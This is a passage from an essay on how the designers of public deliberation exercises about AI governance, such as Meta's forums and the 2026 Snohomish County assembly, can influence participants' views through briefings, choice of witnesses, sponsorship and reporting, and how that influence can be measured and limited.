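Participants may also guess which answer the organisers want and give it. Random assignment doesn't remove this influence, because participants may be guessing from the briefing itself. Someone who reads the charity's briefing may conclude that the company hopes they will say yes.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measure the problem by making it worse on purpose. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, they told some participants that they expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. In one task, people decided how much money to share with a stranger. Those who heard that the researchers expected more generosity gave 38% of the money, and those who heard the opposite gave 32%. Across 11 tasks, the gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations.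 With a stronger message, which began "You will do us a favor if you", the average gap was about 0.6.

If the pressure people normally feel is weaker than these messages, the answer they would give without any pressure lies between the two results. Near 50% support, 0.13 standard deviations is about 6 points. Suppose the milder messages move support to 65% and 59% after briefing A, and to 47% and 41% after briefing B. The gap between the briefings is then between 12 points (59 − 47) and 24 points (65 − 41), so a wish to please can't explain all of it. With the stronger messages, each range might be 30 points wide, and the gap could be anywhere from −12 to 48 points.

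The right range depends on how strong the hints in the session are. The milder message is probably more explicit than anything in a short online survey. But people who have spent a weekend with friendly organisers may feel more obliged to them than someone working alone at a computer feels to the researchers, and de Quidt and colleagues didn't test a setting like that weekend. They found that people responded about as much when the choices were hypothetical as when money was at stake. In a separate test with the stronger message, only about 5% of people did the opposite of what the researchers had asked.

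Designers can run this check at the end by repeating a question with one of the messages, so that it doesn't affect the main answers. The check measures only participants' wish to please the organisers. A briefing that leaves out an important objection can mislead people who don't care what the organisers want, and these bounds would still look reassuringly narrow.

#### Asking again later

A follow-up survey shows how much of the gap between the briefings lasts. Suppose that a month later, 54% of people who read A support the rule and 49% of people who read B do. The gap has shrunk from 18 points to 5, so most of it was temporary.

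The designer needs to contact every group again, including the untaught one, because the news may have changed everyone's mind in the meantime. If 70% of people reply, the designer has to start with about 560 in each group to have 390 left. That would still be too few to detect a gap of 5 points reliably.

As with Helen's change of mind, whether the gap lasts doesn't show whether people learned something. A follow-up also can't detect the effects of anything the two briefings have in common. If both left out the song lyrics, the gap could close completely even though everyone was still missing the same fact.

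#### Whether people changed places

Goyal and colleagues propose looking at whether a session changes who supports a proposal more than whom. They use a measure called Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of participants before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate the parent rule at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If they later rate it at 6, 5 and 8, Ana's rating is now above Ben's and the other two pairs are in the same order, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If instead all three ratings rise by two points, to 4, 7 and 10, the order stays the same and tau is 1.

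At Meta's 2022 forum on the metaverse, which covered 32 countries, the median tau across 71 questions was 0.248 among participants and 0.296 in the control group. At the 2023 forum on chatbots, it was 0.327 among participants and 0.385 in the control group. Participants' rank order changed more than the control group's on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Goyal and colleagues think this suggests that people reconsidered their positions instead of shifting together.

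The control group is essential because people who answer carelessly also change rank. Its tau of 0.385 means that about 31% of pairs of people reversed order without any teaching. Among participants in 2023, about 34% of pairs did, so the forum added only about three reversed pairs in every hundred. The difference is consistent across questions, but most of the reordering would have happened without the forum.

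Tau has a serious weakness as a test of designer influence. A slanted briefing that moves everyone up two points leaves tau at 1, the same value it would have if nobody had moved. One that persuades only half the participants can reorder them as much as an honest discussion would, so a low tau doesn't show that participants thought for themselves.

Goyal and colleagues also looked for the source of such changes in transcripts from a 2021 event where 617 participants discussed mostly political and economic reform. When a group voiced more support for a proposal, its members moved further towards it, even those who hadn't spoken about it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, while new arguments made no detectable difference. But the event had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour because the briefing had already persuaded them. A language model judged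 how well speakers justified their views by whether they gave examples or anecdotes, so a moving but atypical story would have scored well.

Tau also leaves out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey, including people who were undecided at first, who are probably the easiest to influence. At the 2023 forum, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and barely changed in the control group.

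## How designers can limit their influence

Most exercises have too few people to compare the effects of different briefings. The Snohomish County assembly on local government's use of AI, held in spring 2026, finished with 29 residents. If the organisers had split them into two groups and briefed each differently, they could have reliably detected only a gap of about 50 points between the groups. Organisers of a group this small have to limit their influence without being able to measure it.

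New America counts 40 participants, but Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 40 was the organisers' target. Thirty-two people came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end.

KNKX, a local public radio station, reports in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) that participants acted out scenes about AI on the second weekend. In one, someone called about a heart attack and reached an AI operator that didn't seem to understand how serious it was. The participants then wrote recommendations based on what they had experienced. In reality, people answer the county's emergency calls, and an AI tool helps them decide what to ask. A scene in which the tool noticed a heart attack that a tired operator had missed might have led to different recommendations.

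Jillian Youngblood directs Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly. She noticed that separate groups "working with the same information came up with similar ideas", and took this as a sign that the ideas would have broad appeal. But the shared information could also explain why the ideas were similar.

### Outsiders check the briefing

The most common safeguard is to have outsiders review the material before participants read it, as the Dutch carbon storage survey and Meta's 2023 forum both did. This catches false statements and obvious slant, but it works less well for assumptions that all the reviewers share. It is also hard to apply to people who speak in person.

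*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) examines three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms, with 47 jurors in total. A citizens' jury is a small group that hears witnesses, discusses an issue and makes recommendations. A board chose the witnesses, and each jury heard two supporters, two opponents and a "neutral" witness who explained the background. The jurors found the neutral witness helpful, but they and other witnesses questioned his neutrality. One complaint was that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". The supporters and opponents could correct each other, so the witness labelled neutral may have faced the least scrutiny.

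The organisers asked all the witnesses for their slides in advance, but none sent them. Three of the seven later said the organisers should have screened the evidence. Roberts and colleagues suggest publishing recordings instead of vetting slides, so that other experts can check what witnesses say without taking away the witnesses' independence.

A balanced list of speakers can also become unbalanced when people decline their invitations. The Scottish organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, and every woman they invited was unable to come. Two-thirds of the candidates declined because of other commitments. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022) recommends that organisers report what kept witnesses away and what they did about it.

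### Participants choose the experts

Designers can give up some control by letting participants choose which witnesses to hear. Roberts and colleagues rank five ways of choosing witnesses, from worst to best: the body that commissioned the exercise recommends them, an oversight panel chooses them, participants decide how to select them, participants pick them from a list, or participants name them themselves.

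This ranking is based on a principle about who should have power, and no experiment has compared the results of the ranked options. Beginners may not know what they need to hear, or may pick speakers who already agree with them. Two juries on nuclear power in South Australia in 2016 used a compromise. For the second, which had 350 members, a group of interested organisations suggested 160 witnesses, and the jurors added 40 and then chose from the full list. In New South Wales, organisers of an energy jury chose the speakers for the first day and jurors chose those for the second. By then the jurors had a better idea of what was missing, although the first speakers had helped to form that idea.

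Participants in Snohomish had no right to call witnesses, and several asked why they couldn't hear from the county employees for whom they were writing policy. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Wichowsky (2026) quotes the political scientist Hélène Landemore's view that experts should be "on tap, not on top". If participants had been able to call witnesses, staff could have answered their questions without helping to plan the sessions.

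It is easier to let participants choose the questions than the speakers. Participants in the Norwegian poll voted on what to ask the experts, and even a session of a few hours could do the same.

### Opponents write their own material

A designer can let opposing sides make their own cases instead of asking one team to be fair to everyone. In the framing experiments described earlier, people who heard competing arguments were harder to push in one direction. The political theorists Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren argued in 2014 that framing threatens citizens' assemblies, but that a well-designed assembly can counter it by helping participants notice and compare frames.

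In the Scottish juries, every witness the researchers interviewed thought the two-sided format was a problem, mostly because wind farms raise more than two sides. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012) similarly favour presenting several approaches, along with what people value in each and the tensions between them. For example, a company and a campaign for a ban could debate AI companions without mentioning Helen's idea of paying for more day centres.

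A designer could add a third team of people with direct experience, such as care workers or former users. Organisers rarely invite such people as witnesses. At least half of the Scottish witnesses thought such people would have helped, though others considered them unqualified. The teams also need similar budgets. One witness complained that voluntary groups couldn't match the industry's "slick presentations".

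*Deliberation and Framing* argues that citizens can get much of the benefit of deliberation by thinking through the competing arguments that political parties supply. That would save designers a lot of work, but Youngblood points out that the main American parties haven't taken clear positions on AI. Designers will therefore often have to find people to argue the opposing sides.

### Participants record their priorities first

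Designers can ask people what matters to them about the subject before teaching them anything about it. This would have brought out Helen's worry about degradation. After the vote, the organisers could have shown Helen her original reasons and asked whether she still held them.

The priorities people state at the start work better as a reminder than as a standard their final answer must meet. PRISM participants left out values they cared about, and their stated priorities only weakly predicted which responses they preferred. A list of priorities to choose from can also steer people, so the designer should start with an open question.

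It matters when people discuss their values, because those who do so just after a talk on data leaks will probably mention privacy more often. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like* lists a discussion of shared values before the expert presentations, whereas KNKX reports that the assembly began with the presentations.

#### Values a society has already settled

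Designers could also rely on values people already hold. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (spring 2026), the policy scholar John Nelson proposed starting from what Barry Bozeman calls public values, the goals that almost everyone in a society endorses even if they disagree about how to reach them. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 Americans, over 90% supported principles such as free speech and physical safety, and over 80% supported privacy and access to health care. Nelson argues that people's views on a new technology can change quickly as they learn about it, while the values behind those views change slowly. These values also come from generations of argument and compromise, so they don't depend on one designer's briefing.

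But they don't settle every question. For example, safety is a reason to support the rule on alerting parents about self-harm, while privacy is a reason to oppose it. Bozeman's figures measure how many people endorse each value, not how much of one people would give up for the other, so they don't show which should take priority. Whoever turns the values into a rule has to make that choice, which gives them much the same influence as someone who writes a briefing.

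Nelson recognises that people who agree on "fairness" disagree about what is fair in practice, and he wants more public deliberation. His approach is most useful where the values agree. One of his examples is a right to have a person review an automated loan decision. The Snohomish assembly recommended something similar for residents harmed by an algorithm. Designers could base such rules largely on settled values and reserve the teaching for questions where those values conflict.

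### Fewer facts, and permission not to answer

A shorter briefing contains fewer examples, numbers and stories that could sway people. For the parent rule, participants need to know how often alerts would be wrong, who would receive them and what would happen next. They don't need a history of AI or a demonstration of the company's best product.

Experts may find it hard to accept limits on their presentations. The Scottish organisers asked witnesses to keep their talks simple, but evaluators found some of the talks too complex. At least three witnesses thought their job was to educate the jurors, although the organisers had asked most of them to present a perspective.

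The philosopher Thomas Christiano would reduce the need for teaching by letting citizens set the aims and experts choose the means. John Parkinson objects that citizens rightly care about means too. For example, a parent may want an AI company to protect teenagers without wanting it to read their conversations. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests two other tasks for assemblies: setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Both probably require less technical teaching than choosing a safety test for a model.

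Designers also risk cutting too much information. One Snohomish group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred something closer to 5%. To choose sensibly, they would need to know how often employees make mistakes on the same task. Without it, the first number anyone suggests may anchor their choice. A reasonable test for including a fact is whether people on any side say it could change their vote.

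Some people will still have no view, and a "no opinion" option lets them say so instead of inventing one. Tired participants can also choose it to avoid thinking about the question. If 45 people support the parent rule, 30 oppose it and 25 have no opinion, support is 45% of everyone but 60% of those with a view, so the designer should publish all three counts. It would also help to separate "I have no view" from "I need to know something first", with space to say what they need to know. The second group's replies would show what the briefing had left out.

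### Participants change the question

The Snohomish organisers didn't give participants a template for their recommendations. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) quotes Youngblood as saying "they start with a blank page". But National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* had already announced that the assembly would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". This wording takes for granted that the county should use AI, and suggests what a good use would achieve.

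Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centers, but she said the facilitators kept bringing the group back to the official subject. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and after some argument the facilitators included them as an appendix to the final report.

Youngblood said the facilitators set limits because they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls. An open agenda can reward the most persistent people in the room, and if each group rewrites the questions, nobody can compare the groups' answers.

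Designers could ask everyone the same few questions and let participants add others by vote. An assembly that meets over several weekends can hold this vote at the end of the first weekend, which leaves time to find speakers. The organisers should also publish the topics they refused and explain why.

### Somebody still decides what counts as balance

Each safeguard leaves someone with influence, because somebody has to pick the reviewers, write the first list of witnesses and decide which opponents deserve a team. There is no neutral rule for deciding which groups to include. Suppose a group that believes AI companions have feelings wants to write a briefing. Including the group makes its belief look mainstream, while leaving it out closes off a question that some participants might want to raise.

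I think this objection is right, but the safeguards are still useful. Designers can't remove all their influence, but they can divide what remains among people who disagree, publish what each of them did, and let others contest it. One body might choose the reviewers and another the questions, while each side nominates its own speakers. In South Australia, for example, the organisations that wrote most of the witness list couldn't block the 40 names that jurors added.

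Publishing records of the process lets critics examine it. Two of the projects that Roberts and colleagues reviewed were streamed live or offered recordings of the witnesses. MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step towards developing a more transparent* process links to more than 15 hours of discussion from an assembly in Oregon. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* warns that if a single AI model turned public input into a constitution, the only justifications on record would come from the company that built it. A dialogue between several models might at least leave a record of rejected positions, although a few companies would still control the models.

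Participants also need to hear from critics before they vote. A designer could publish the briefing two weeks early, invite objections and give participants the objections with the replies. This gives people with a motive to find a slant the material and time to look for it. However, it favours organised groups that have the staff to respond, and it won't reveal an assumption that all the critics share.

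### When the seller pays for the lesson

Sponsorship needs separate treatment because a sponsor can influence the result without changing the briefing. A company that pays for a forum can decide which products the public discusses, when the forum takes place and what happens to the answers. Meta's 2023 forum produced some answers that were inconvenient for the company, but Meta had chosen the subject and was free to ignore them.

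Involving several companies, as the November 2025 forum on AI agents did, makes it harder for any one of them to favour its own product, but it doesn't help with interests they all share. For example, six companies that build or use AI agents are unlikely to ask the public whether anyone should be selling agents yet.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a more permanent body, a council of 100 representative Americans who would choose three constitutions for AI models. Members would first have a three-month briefing, using material from AI experts in government and industry. A government centre would probably help vet the material, but the industry would still help teach the people who choose the rules for its models. AI labs also fund work on democracy inspired by random selection and deliberation, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI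 and Democratic Publics*, so even research on these methods isn't fully separate from the companies.

Landemore's own proposals have moved away from placing citizens' assemblies inside AI companies. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, she described an earlier idea, developed with the philosopher John Tasioulas, of either adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the appointed members with one. In September 2026, she and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, called for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI labs and national governments (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore, 2026).

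Landemore and Tang's argument is about trust between rivals. They compare AI companies and countries to hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and will do so if they expect the others to leave. Leaving for the hare stands for racing ahead alone instead of slowing down together. To stay, the hunters need to verify what the others are doing and need a witness they all believe. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival if the labs engage them and they judge by the labs' own risk thresholds.

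The same reasoning applies to a familiarization session. Even if a company's session is fair, people who distrust the company have no good way of knowing that. Tech Policy Press's *Toward Representative AI Governance* cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle limits on AI.

Independent evidence is harder to get than independent funding. An assembly on the most advanced models would need to learn about them, and the people who know most about them work for the labs. Excluding these people would repeat the Snohomish mistake of keeping out county staff. It would be better for the assembly to call lab employees as witnesses, with critics there to question them, and for someone other than the labs to fund the assembly and choose its programme.

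Snohomish came fairly close to this arrangement. Five foundations paid for the assembly, and the speakers included academics, a former prime minister of Norway and leaders of AI companies. One speaker, Al Hleileh, runs Civic Marketplace, a company in government purchasing. Participants asked him what happens to their data when someone buys a vendor, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision. Barrett and Greene report these questions in an article that Civic Marketplace supported and helped to write, so their account may flatter the company. The KNKX reporter was also involved, having spoken to the assembly about earlier reporting on cities' use of ChatGPT.

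The evaluation had a similar weakness. The Herald calls it independent, but the organisation responsible for it also advised on the assembly's design. An evaluator who helped plan a session has a reason to overlook its faults. Foundations have their own views about AI too, so a local assembly should disclose its funders and advisers as carefully as a company would.

### How to report and use the answers

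Organisers should publish everything participants saw during a session, including videos, slides and scripts for any role play. They should also list who wrote each item, who paid, which experts declined and which topics they ruled out. Readers can then judge whether participants might have answered differently after a different lesson.

If the designer tested rival briefings, the report should give the result for each one, not only an average. For the parent rule, it would show a range from 44% to 62%.

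A small assembly can't offer such a range, but it can say that everyone had the same teaching and publish the vote counts. In Snohomish, a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. A recommendation against using AI to replace an entire department or type of job received 79%. If all 29 people voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have been enough. The final report listed proposals with between 50% and 80% support in a separate category, which is more informative than dropping them.

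Those who use the answers should explain their decisions too. Before the assembly, the Herald reported that the county council would be expected to say which proposals it would adopt and why. The council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). A company could commit to doing the same before it sees the results, when it doesn't yet know which answers it will want to ignore.

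If a majority supports a rule after every competent briefing, a developer has a fairly good case for putting it in a constitution. If majority support depends on which briefing people receive, the developer should not make it a fixed rule. It could, for example, offer parental alerts as a setting that families choose together, or try them for six months and ask again. If it has to choose one behaviour for everyone, it should present the choice as its own.

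Developers who train models on people's answers should record which briefing each person received. If someone later finds a serious error in one briefing, the developers can remove the affected answers and retrain the model.
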